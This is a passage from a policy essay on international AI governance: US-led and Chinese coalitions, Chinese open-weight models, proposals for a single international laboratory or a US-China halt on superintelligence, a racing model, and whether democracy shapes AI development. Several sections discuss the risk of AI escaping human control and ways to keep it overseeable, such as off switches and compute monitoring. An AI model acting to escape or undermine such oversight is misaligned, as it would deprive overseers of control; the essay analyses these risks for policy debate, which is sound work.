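China is recruiting too. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The organisation began work a year later with 29 founding members, slightly more than Pax Silica had at the time. These totals are a poor measure of influence, since both groups require little of new members and a state can join both.

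Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, which lets it seek investment from each. It borders China, so good relations with Beijing are hard to give up, and it has minerals that the United States wants. Its dual membership matters little to Washington if the aim is to secure minerals, because a mine can supply American allies whatever other organisations the government belongs to. It matters more if Kazakhstan is to receive advanced chips, which could end up in China.

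In August 2026, Reuters reported that American officials had drafted a letter telling partners not to hold "duplicative" memberships. The draft is evidence that officials were considering this demand, but not that any government received it. The declaration of December 2025 contains no such condition, and neither Bureaucracy Times nor Times of Oman mentions one in its account of the November declaration.

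The United States would have two reasons to demand exclusivity. If members can collect benefits from both sides, each side gets less loyalty for what it spends, and the United States might share sensitive information with governments that also work closely with China. But the demand would be risky while the American offer consists mainly of a buying service, a curriculum and a fund of uncertain size. A country asked to give up China's organisation would reasonably want something firmer in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips. The demand would also conflict with Helberg's description of Pax Silica as a "very flexible" partnership and a "two-way street".

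The Atlantic Council identifies another problem with keeping members loyal. Pax Silica's early members still depended on outside countries for raw minerals, and those countries want to refine the minerals at home instead of exporting ore. The Council recommends a fund to build refineries there, which would give those countries a reason to prefer Pax Silica to China. It also argues that members must see value in the coalition "beyond the next three years", or roughly past the end of Trump's term.

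### Chinese open-weight models as a rival offer

China's most effective offer may not need an organisation. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, usually without charging a licence fee. Users need not send their data abroad, and they would keep the model even if relations with China deteriorated. The Pax Silica declarations contain no comparable guarantee. More customers had reason to value such a guarantee after a US directive led Anthropic to suspend its leading models in June 2026.

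Kimi K3.1 Pro is good enough for most purposes. A tax office, for example, will often care less about the model's lag of about three months than about its price and being able to run it on local machines.

The offer has limits. A downloaded model does not improve by itself, and Chinese developers could stop publishing their best work at any time. Running large models also requires many advanced chips, and China can barely make enough for its own companies, so countries that want Chinese models may still want American hardware.

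That complicates the idea that spreading American technology will align countries with the United States. A Pax Silica member could run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips. Washington would then have influence over the country's future hardware supplies but little over the model its officials and companies use every day. The United States could discourage this by attaching conditions to its chips, though many customers would resent being told which software to run. It could also publish better open models. The AI Opportunity statement already supports both open and closed models, but the best American open-weight model still trails Kimi.

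## The case for including rivals and poorer countries

Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies, but it is still meant to reduce their dependence on China. Critics of both this kind of coalition and coalitions of democracies argue that the worst dangers of advanced AI, such as an engineered disease or a system that escapes human control, would reach everyone, wherever they started. These critics would involve China from the beginning, and some would also have poorer countries help write the rules.

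### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

Ryan, a former UN official, agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market. He objects to the international half of Amodei's plan, in which wide membership is a long-term hope. He warns that large-scale disasters caused by such models could also destabilise fragile states and fuel wars.

The danger crosses borders, so the rules have to apply wherever someone might build a dangerous system. Ryan thinks a closed group would struggle to achieve this, because inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the members distrust, and because governments are more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates the problem of access, since its Chinese developer could have released it even if every democracy had a testing law.

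Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. He would also create a body, wider than any single coalition, with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He doesn't explain how the body would enforce a decision against the United States or China.

Ryan accepts that verification is difficult. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. The episode also suggests that including rivals is not enough, since the country that rejected the draft was the leading democracy.

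His argument applies mainly to the coalition's safety goals, since five countries can usefully share intelligence or give up AI-powered repression without anyone else.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a more radical objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's original "entente" essay, which called for democracies to scale up AI quickly. He expects that if democracies try this, China will race too and both sides will cut corners on safety.

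He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either finishes. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people, is a suicide race, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, it matters little which country builds AGI first.

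Tegmark would let companies develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, as fast as they like if it meets national safety standards. A developer of AGI would first have to show, with numbers, that its system was safe enough, much as jet engine makers must show a low failure rate. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

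This plan needs little trust at the start, because no government wants its own companies to release something uncontrollable. But it requires both governments to believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thought its own scientists could manage the risk would be tempted to continue in secret.

The main disagreement may be over which danger is more likely. A reader commenting under the essay suspects that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than a catastrophic loss of control, while people who worry most about AI itself believe the opposite. Someone who holds the first view may accept a dangerous race to keep China from winning. Amodei has since moved part of the way towards Tegmark. By September 2026 he was calling for slower development, though he still wanted democracies to stay ahead.

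### Does seeking a lead gain time or use it up?

The supporters' argument about racing depends on four premises:

1. A developer with a clear lead can slow down to make its systems safer without losing first place.
2. A coalition can lengthen its lead by pooling resources and denying chips to its rival.
3. It will use the extra time for caution.
4. Its rival will not react in a way that cancels the benefit, for example by spending more or taking greater risks.

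Tegmark rejects the last two. He expects each side to speed up in response to the other, so that the time gained is never used for safety.

The simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows how both effects could work at once. Teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. This is the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, but each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

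Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. Let *s* be the leader's level of safety and *e* the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose any level of safety up to *d*/*e* without tempting the follower to gamble, and it can be completely safe if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

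Some invented numbers show what this means for a coalition:

| Situation | Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*d*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coalition acts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| It gains a longer lead and the rival stays calm | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| It gains the same lead but provokes the rival | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

In this model, a policy makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, which favours a joint project such as Belfield's over a coalition whose companies still compete with one another.

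The model assumes that the first system decides everything, that caution always slows a team down, and that the teams cannot make a binding agreement, so it leaves out the treaty that critics want. It also cannot be used to estimate how much a particular export control would increase the lead or the enmity.

The actual race offers only weak evidence on that. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before American controls began, so this effort may not be simply a reaction to them, though it looks like one.

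The controls have not prevented talks. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and three days later Xi Jinping still called for the US and China to coordinate on AI safety. But analysts expect the new limits to test the current truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The amount of time safety requires also matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Anthropic hopes to extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Either lead would be valuable if a new model needed a few more months of testing. But Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short to learn how to control superintelligence, and no coalition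 expects to be five years ahead.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose ending the race to develop advanced AI by giving the work to a single international laboratory, whose members would ban everyone else from doing it.

The ban would apply to any training run that used more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Governments would require cloud companies, which rent out most of the necessary chips, to block larger runs. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal.

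The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and redesign them until it could prove they were safe. It would then slowly make them more powerful, and would stop if the proof failed. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its researchers would need security clearance. The first products would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, because the laboratory could focus early on systems built for particular research problems. Sharing the results with another member would cost almost nothing.

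Membership would be open to every country, though only vetted scientists would see the most sensitive research. China could join on the same terms as Canada, by enforcing the ban. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to any state that stayed out or broke the rules. The rewards and penalties are much the same as in Amodei's coalition, but admission depends on what a government allows its developers to build, regardless of how it treats its citizens.

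Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible. It is probably less feasible now than in 2023, when they were writing about a handful of American companies. Developers in several countries now train models above the limit they proposed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that much computing. The laboratory would also need a neutral host country. They suggest Singapore, partly for its good relations with both powers, but Singapore has since signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Beijing may no longer consider it neutral.

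A single laboratory would also concentrate a great deal of power. The proposal has no voting rules, so a small country cannot tell how much influence it would get in return for giving up its right to build.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of control. People could keep using today's models.

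The draft treats training runs according to their size:

| Arithmetic operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Governments would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because the technology for checking chips remotely is not ready.

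The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model at today's prohibited limit with a hundredth of the computing, an amount that would need no approval. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them.

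They admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful inventions, hurt industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Authoritarian governments could also abuse the monitoring. They answer that without an agreement, perhaps ten people or fewer would end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it, but it is less reassuring to a researcher whom the state is already watching.

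The draft gives China, the main rival, a leading role but offers most other countries much less. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which could later add states with significant power or influence over AI. Other signatories would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to sign could face sanctions, and members might take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. Kenya's government, for example, could reasonably prefer a coalition of democracies that at least had to compete for its support.

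### The coalition's reply

Supporters of a coalition can point out that neither design is close to adoption. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) of Chatham House explain why in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The United States has most of the leading companies and sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain them. UN bodies and forums such as the G20 have made little progress, and most cannot enforce anything.

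This is a good objection to waiting for a universal treaty but a weaker argument for the coalition, because the US government, which would lead it, is one of the two blocking binding rules. Members could more easily trust each other's inspectors, but they would still need Washington to accept limits on American companies.

Wilkinson and colleagues instead think that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, as when the financial crash of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, and that governments should prepare for one. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable and setting up emergency lines between governments. A coalition could do most of this work and then offer the result to China. The obvious weakness is that a crisis caused by uncontrollable AI might leave no chance to respond.

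Supporters also say that a coalition can start small and grow, as Amodei intends. That may work for countries such as Indonesia or Brazil, but a coalition could admit nearly every country and still leave out China, the country it was racing against. Amodei's standards require members to give up AI-powered repression, so the Chinese government could not join without changing how it rules.

An agreement limited to safety would avoid this difficulty, because it could require tests and accident reports without covering censorship. *We Must Pace the Frontier* allows for such an agreement alongside the coalition. It is unclear whether Beijing would negotiate seriously with governments trying to keep it behind in AI.

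### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both governments published commitments.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, includes two on AI. The countries would establish an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House published matching commitments. Neither government promised to limit, test or inspect any model.

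The channel could still be useful. If a Chinese model began attacking American networks by accident, a quick warning from Beijing might prevent Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Public statements also did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

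Reports from November differ on whether the US-China AI dialogue had started. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that it had. Six days later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced broader statements but nothing comparable in writing. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's remark that the countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, not the agreement Bessent described. By 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen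 (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Reports also mentioned an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does not list them. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted very unlikely under his administration, whatever China wants. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

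So far, the talks suggest that rivals can discuss AI safety while one restricts the other's access to chips. They do not show whether China would accept inspections or a limit on its models under those restrictions, because the United States has not publicly proposed either.

### What poorer countries have asked for

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, poorer countries mostly depend on the United States or China for advanced AI, and many put access to computing power, data and infrastructure ahead of writing their own AI rules. They have also asked for a say in the rules other countries write. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, calls for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" in governing AI.

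Poorer countries started with little say in AI governance. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven major governance initiatives outside the UN in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mainly in the global South, took part in none. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state, but neither can bind a government or a company.

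Ryan complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits. Many have hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, weak defences against cyberattacks and economies that rely on a few digital platforms. He would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. They might, for example, ask developers to test whether a model can attack the older software that their banks and power companies still use, a risk that a committee of rich countries could easily overlook.

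A seat on such a committee would cost a coalition much less than a shipment of chips, and the seat would be harder to withdraw in a dispute. But the governments that most need a voice have the least bargaining power, and a finance minister who has to choose between a seat and a data centre may well take the data centre and let others set the standards. China's rival organisation could also offer these governments a seat, which gives them a reason to ask both sides for more.

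## Does democracy make a difference to how AI is developed?

A government that can choose between American and Chinese offers has reason to ask whether it matters that one side is democratic. Supporters of a democratic coalition think it does, but they tend to run four claims together:

- Democracies are better at innovation, so they are likely to lead in AI.
- Democracies develop AI more safely.
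- AI strengthens authoritarian governments, so it matters who leads.
- A democracy with a decisive lead would use it well.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, an autocracy could be inventive but careless, and a democracy could treat its own citizens well but bully its allies.

### Democracy and innovation

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that open societies have generally outperformed closed ones because they make better use of people's talents. One possible reason, given by the philosopher Karl Popper, is that people discover mistakes sooner where they can criticise ideas freely. But an authoritarian government can concentrate money and researchers on a priority without having to persuade voters.

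Democracies innovate more on average. In an LSE comparison, South Korea, France and the United States innovate more than expected for the size of their economies. However, so do China and Vietnam, while India and Indonesia score poorly. The average also doesn't show that democracy is the cause, since rich countries tend to be democratic and can afford more research.

Economists get closer to cause and effect by following countries as their political systems change. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) tested Popper's idea on 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They compared the change in patenting after a country became democratic with the change over the same years in countries that did not, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between the two groups. They found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often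 others cited them or how original they were.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, using data on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. They used a different statistical method and counted trademark applications as well as patent applications. A trademark often protects a new brand rather than an invention, so the choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement.

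Democracy may help only indirectly, by letting information circulate. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, tested this on 121 countries from 2000 to 2010, using an index of press freedom to measure information flow. They estimate that a country moving from clear autocracy to clear democracy would gain about 6 percent more patents through freer information flow. That gain is small, and in one test democracy's direct effect was negative and about six times as large as the indirect one. The overall effect in that test was also negative, though not statistically distinguishable from zero.

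Research on universities also suggests that intellectual freedom helps innovation. Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Less academic freedom leads to less innovation*, link declining academic freedom to fewer patents. *Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries*, a study of universities, scientists and major discoveries since 1900, finds that countries with better political institutions produce more frontier research, including more work that wins Nobel Prizes. Autocracies concentrate on fewer fields but excel in some of them, as the Soviet Union did in aerospace and imperial Germany did in chemistry. China has made AI a national priority, so democracies cannot count on being more inventive in AI even if they are more inventive overall.

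### The count of notable models

Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI, since companies keep many of their methods secret. Epoch AI's list of notable models is a more direct measure. Epoch AI considers a model notable if, for example, it set a new record or many people use it. The United States produced 59 of these models in 2025 and China 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, puts the country's total at eight.

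The numbers depend on the date of the count because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50, 30 and 5, but the ratio between the United States and China is almost the same in both sets of numbers.

Two of these three countries are democracies, and South Korea did impressively for its size, producing nearly as many notable models per head as the United States and about six times as many as China. Without the United States, though, the comparison would be between South Korea's eight models and China's 35. Most democracies produce few notable models or none, so democracy alone is not enough to produce many.

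AI has one dominant democracy, the United States, and one strong autocracy, China, and many other differences between them could explain the result equally well. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure, although that figure leaves out much state funding. The United States also has most of the world's AI chips and restricts China's access to them. With as many chips, China might have produced more models under the same political system. To isolate the effect of democracy, researchers would need to compare many countries that train advanced models, including some whose political systems change, and there are too few such countries.

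The American advantage that owes most to openness is probably the country's appeal to foreign researchers, and a country can lose that appeal while remaining a democracy. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI.

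### The Chernobyl argument

The claim that democracies develop AI more safely often relies on a comparison with Soviet disasters. Before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet authorities had hidden a dangerous design flaw from its operators. Soviet planners also dried up most of the Aral Sea by diverting its rivers to irrigate cotton. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute both disasters to secrecy, suppression of dissent, centrally set targets and a reluctance to report bad news. AI safety researchers warn against developing powerful systems under the same conditions.

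Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, gives two reasons to expect such failures from an authoritarian government. A dictator whom nobody can contradict may act too confidently on a mistaken belief, and will probably care more about staying in power than about risks to the public. Bengio compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that uses only one interpretation of its data, and a democracy to one that takes all the plausible interpretations into account.

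The mechanism is believable, because an engineer who fears punishment has a reason to hide a fault. But Chernobyl and the Aral Sea are examples chosen because they fit, and democracies have had comparable failures. A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Boeing admitted that its employees had misled American regulators about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

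In both cases, public inquiries and the press later established much of what had gone wrong. Democracies may therefore be better at exposing and correcting failures than at avoiding them. This helps with AI accidents small enough to learn from, but it would help much less with the irreversible catastrophes that worry Bengio most.

The advantage also depends on information reaching people outside the project. A democracy would lose much of it by training its frontier models in military secrecy, which Belfield's proposal for a cluster guarded by American security agencies might require. Competition can also reduce the advantage, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that democracies will be tempted to cut corners if the race is close.

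### Disclosure and rules in 2026

The three leading American developers publish more about the risks of their models than Chinese developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of two other American companies, xAI and Meta, and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All five lower-ranked companies had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk and in their plans for handling it. The presence of xAI and Meta in this group is evidence that a country's political system does not largely determine how careful its developers are.

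By July 2026, xAI and Meta had joined the other three in publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who has authority to decide. The timing suggests that legal duties can get companies to act when concern for their reputation alone did not. But a democracy has to choose to impose such duties, and some of the pressure on American companies came from Europe.

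American AI law mostly requires disclosure. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that his company supported, and says developers should have to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now wants mandatory outside testing, but Congress has not passed a law requiring it.

Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so it is also a form of censorship. Chinese rules are much weaker on the dangers that worry Amodei. *AI Safety in China #23*, a Concordia AI newsletter on Chinese policy, reports that a recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law promises better monitoring of AI risks but creates no new binding duties for developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state research academy has invited companies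 to register for its safety assessments.

Chinese institutions also sometimes disclose bad results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank acknowledges that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gives this a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool after security problems emerged in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and other Chinese researchers disclosed a flaw and published a fix. In July, Concordia AI launched a new version of its own platform for monitoring frontier models and reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*).

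These examples count against the simplest version of the Chernobyl argument, but they are a weak test of it because flaws in commercial software embarrass companies rather than the Communist Party. Chinese officials might be much less open about a failure in a police or military system. The US government would also classify many such failures, but journalists, courts and Congress would have some chance of uncovering them.

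American developers are also secretive about how they build their models. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of some models or how long they took to train. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders examine and test the models directly. But outsiders still cannot see the data or internal risk assessments behind them. A regulator would want the weights as well as this information, and developers in neither country reliably provide both.

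### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that AI strengthens authoritarian rule. It examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether selling it to the police makes companies more innovative.

To measure unrest, the researchers used a global database of news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They used official software registrations to identify what 7,837 companies had developed.

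Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have increased both unrest and purchases, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people gather to protest but should have little direct effect on police purchases. The results were similar when they looked only at the unrest that the weather predicted.

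The technology also seems to have helped the police limit unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect calmer conditions in more modern cities. Police forces with more AI later hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

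Companies benefited as well. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent that included commercial products. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Companies without contracts did not appear to be harmed.

Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its progress in AI depends mainly on repression. They describe most of the new software as small inventions. They also note that government demand can stimulate innovation in democracies, citing the American military research that led to the internet.

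Beraja and colleagues' results are harder to apply to frontier models. Police contracts can give a facial-recognition company money and huge numbers of face images, but a developer of language models needs different data and far more compute, and has a much larger private market. The unrest data may also have gaps. Beraja and colleagues argue that China rarely censors news of local protests, and their protest counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia. But people under closer surveillance may be less willing to talk to journalists, in which case AI would appear to reduce unrest by more than it does.

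More recent arguments extend the concern to AI in general. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that autocrats have always had to rely on people who might turn against them. Economic growth requires skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and an effective army can become a rival centre of power. Advanced AI could reduce the need for both workers and soldiers. This is a prediction, but the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found is a small early sign of how it might happen.

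Even if AI strengthens autocracies, a democratic lead in AI would not necessarily weaken them. China already has capable facial recognition and could keep using it even if American models were better. A shortage of chips might limit how many people the police can monitor with more demanding systems, such as those that read private messages and infer the writer's views. A lead could matter more outside China, where it could make it harder for China to coerce other countries and give their governments another supplier. But switching suppliers would not help the people under surveillance if the new supplier sold similar tools without limits on surveillance, as could happen with American sales to the Gulf monarchies.

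### Power over foreigners

Elections and courts restrain a democratic government mainly on behalf of its own citizens. A decisive lead in AI would give that government the most power over foreigners, who cannot vote it out of office.

Amodei's proposals reflect this difference. He would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, and he sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. He also wants to stop the US government from buying Americans' personal data. He would ask other members to adopt similar safeguards, which would protect Canadians from the Canadian government but not from the American one. According to Brookings, the US directive that led Anthropic to suspend its models in June applied specifically to foreign nationals.

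A country's record of respecting rights at home is limited evidence of how it would treat other countries if it became dominant. It is still some evidence, since voters and newspapers sometimes object to what their government does abroad. A binding say in how the coalition uses its most powerful systems would protect an ally more, but in most American-led plans the US government would make those decisions.

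### Members that become less democratic

Members could also become less democratic after they join. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside and within hours voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. The court said that lawmakers were able to vote so quickly partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

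AI could remove this kind of restraint. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee such weapons alongside commanders. For example, a judge or legal review panel could control an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Either method would have to work even if a leader who controlled the army tried to replace the judge or retrain the weapons.

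Amodei also worries about companies. He cites the East India Company, which came to act like a state, and writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. One check on private power he cites is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he says the industry should look for stronger ones. A coalition of governments could help by requiring such checks everywhere, so that companies could not escape them by moving. But its members would also depend on a few companies for their defence, and so would be reluctant to confront them.

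Self-interest may not keep members democratic. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) studied about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 and found that hybrid regimes, which lie between democracy and autocracy, were associated with roughly 20 percent lower GDP per head. In *The Economic Consequences of Democratic Backsliding*, Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues (2025) found that democratic decline within individual American states had economic costs. These costs evidently did not prevent the decline, perhaps because the politicians responsible for it gained more than they lost.

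Bengio argues for involving several democracies because any one of them might fail. If one country had the most advanced AI and its democracy collapsed, everyone could be at risk. He proposes a network of laboratories in different democracies that share their progress, so that if one democracy fell, the others would have AI of comparable power.

This is a strong argument only for a coalition in which several members have frontier systems that they can run without permission from the others. A coalition whose best models and chips were under American control would give its members some protection against a failure of democracy in Canada or South Korea, since Washington could cut off supplies, but very little against a failure in the United States. It could make such a failure worse, because a president who seized power would inherit the coalition's military systems and its hold over the chip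 supply.

Bengio would also make the laboratories independent non-profits and forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance, because he fears that such use would start an arms race. But Amodei's coalition is meant to secure military and economic superiority for democracies. Supporters of the coalition who quote Bengio on the dangers of autocracy should explain why they leave out this part of his plan.

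### Who would judge the members

Besides limits on weapons and data purchases, Amodei suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. But he also promises that members will keep full authority over their own affairs, and requiring these safeguards will conflict with that promise as soon as a member breaks the rules. He doesn't say who would settle the conflict.

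The coalition could use existing democracy ratings to choose its members, but India would be a problem. In their 2025 reports, the Swedish-based research institute V-Dem classed India as an "electoral autocracy" and the American organisation Freedom House rated it "partly free". Phillips-Robins and colleagues count it as a democracy, and their comparison puts democracies well ahead of China only if it includes India's electricity. The coalition would have to exclude one of its most useful potential members under a strict test, but a loose test would do little to prevent repression.

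General ratings also measure the wrong thing, because they cover elections, courts and the press, whereas Amodei's standard concerns what a government does with AI. A country with free elections could still buy its citizens' data in bulk and analyse it with AI. To apply that standard, inspectors would need to see police contracts, surveillance systems and the rules for autonomous weapons, much of which governments keep secret.

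The European Union has found it hard to discipline members after they join. Candidates must meet democratic standards, but the EU can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but neither case led to a suspension. Withholding money proved easier because it did not require unanimity, and in December 2022 EU governments froze €6.3 billion intended for Hungary.

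An AI coalition could copy the more successful method by requiring a recent review before each new delivery of chips and letting a majority of members block the delivery. This would work reasonably well against a country that needs new chips every few years, though the coalition could not take back models or surveillance software that the country already had. It would not work against the United States, which supplies the chips, unless allies were prepared to withhold lithography machines or memory.

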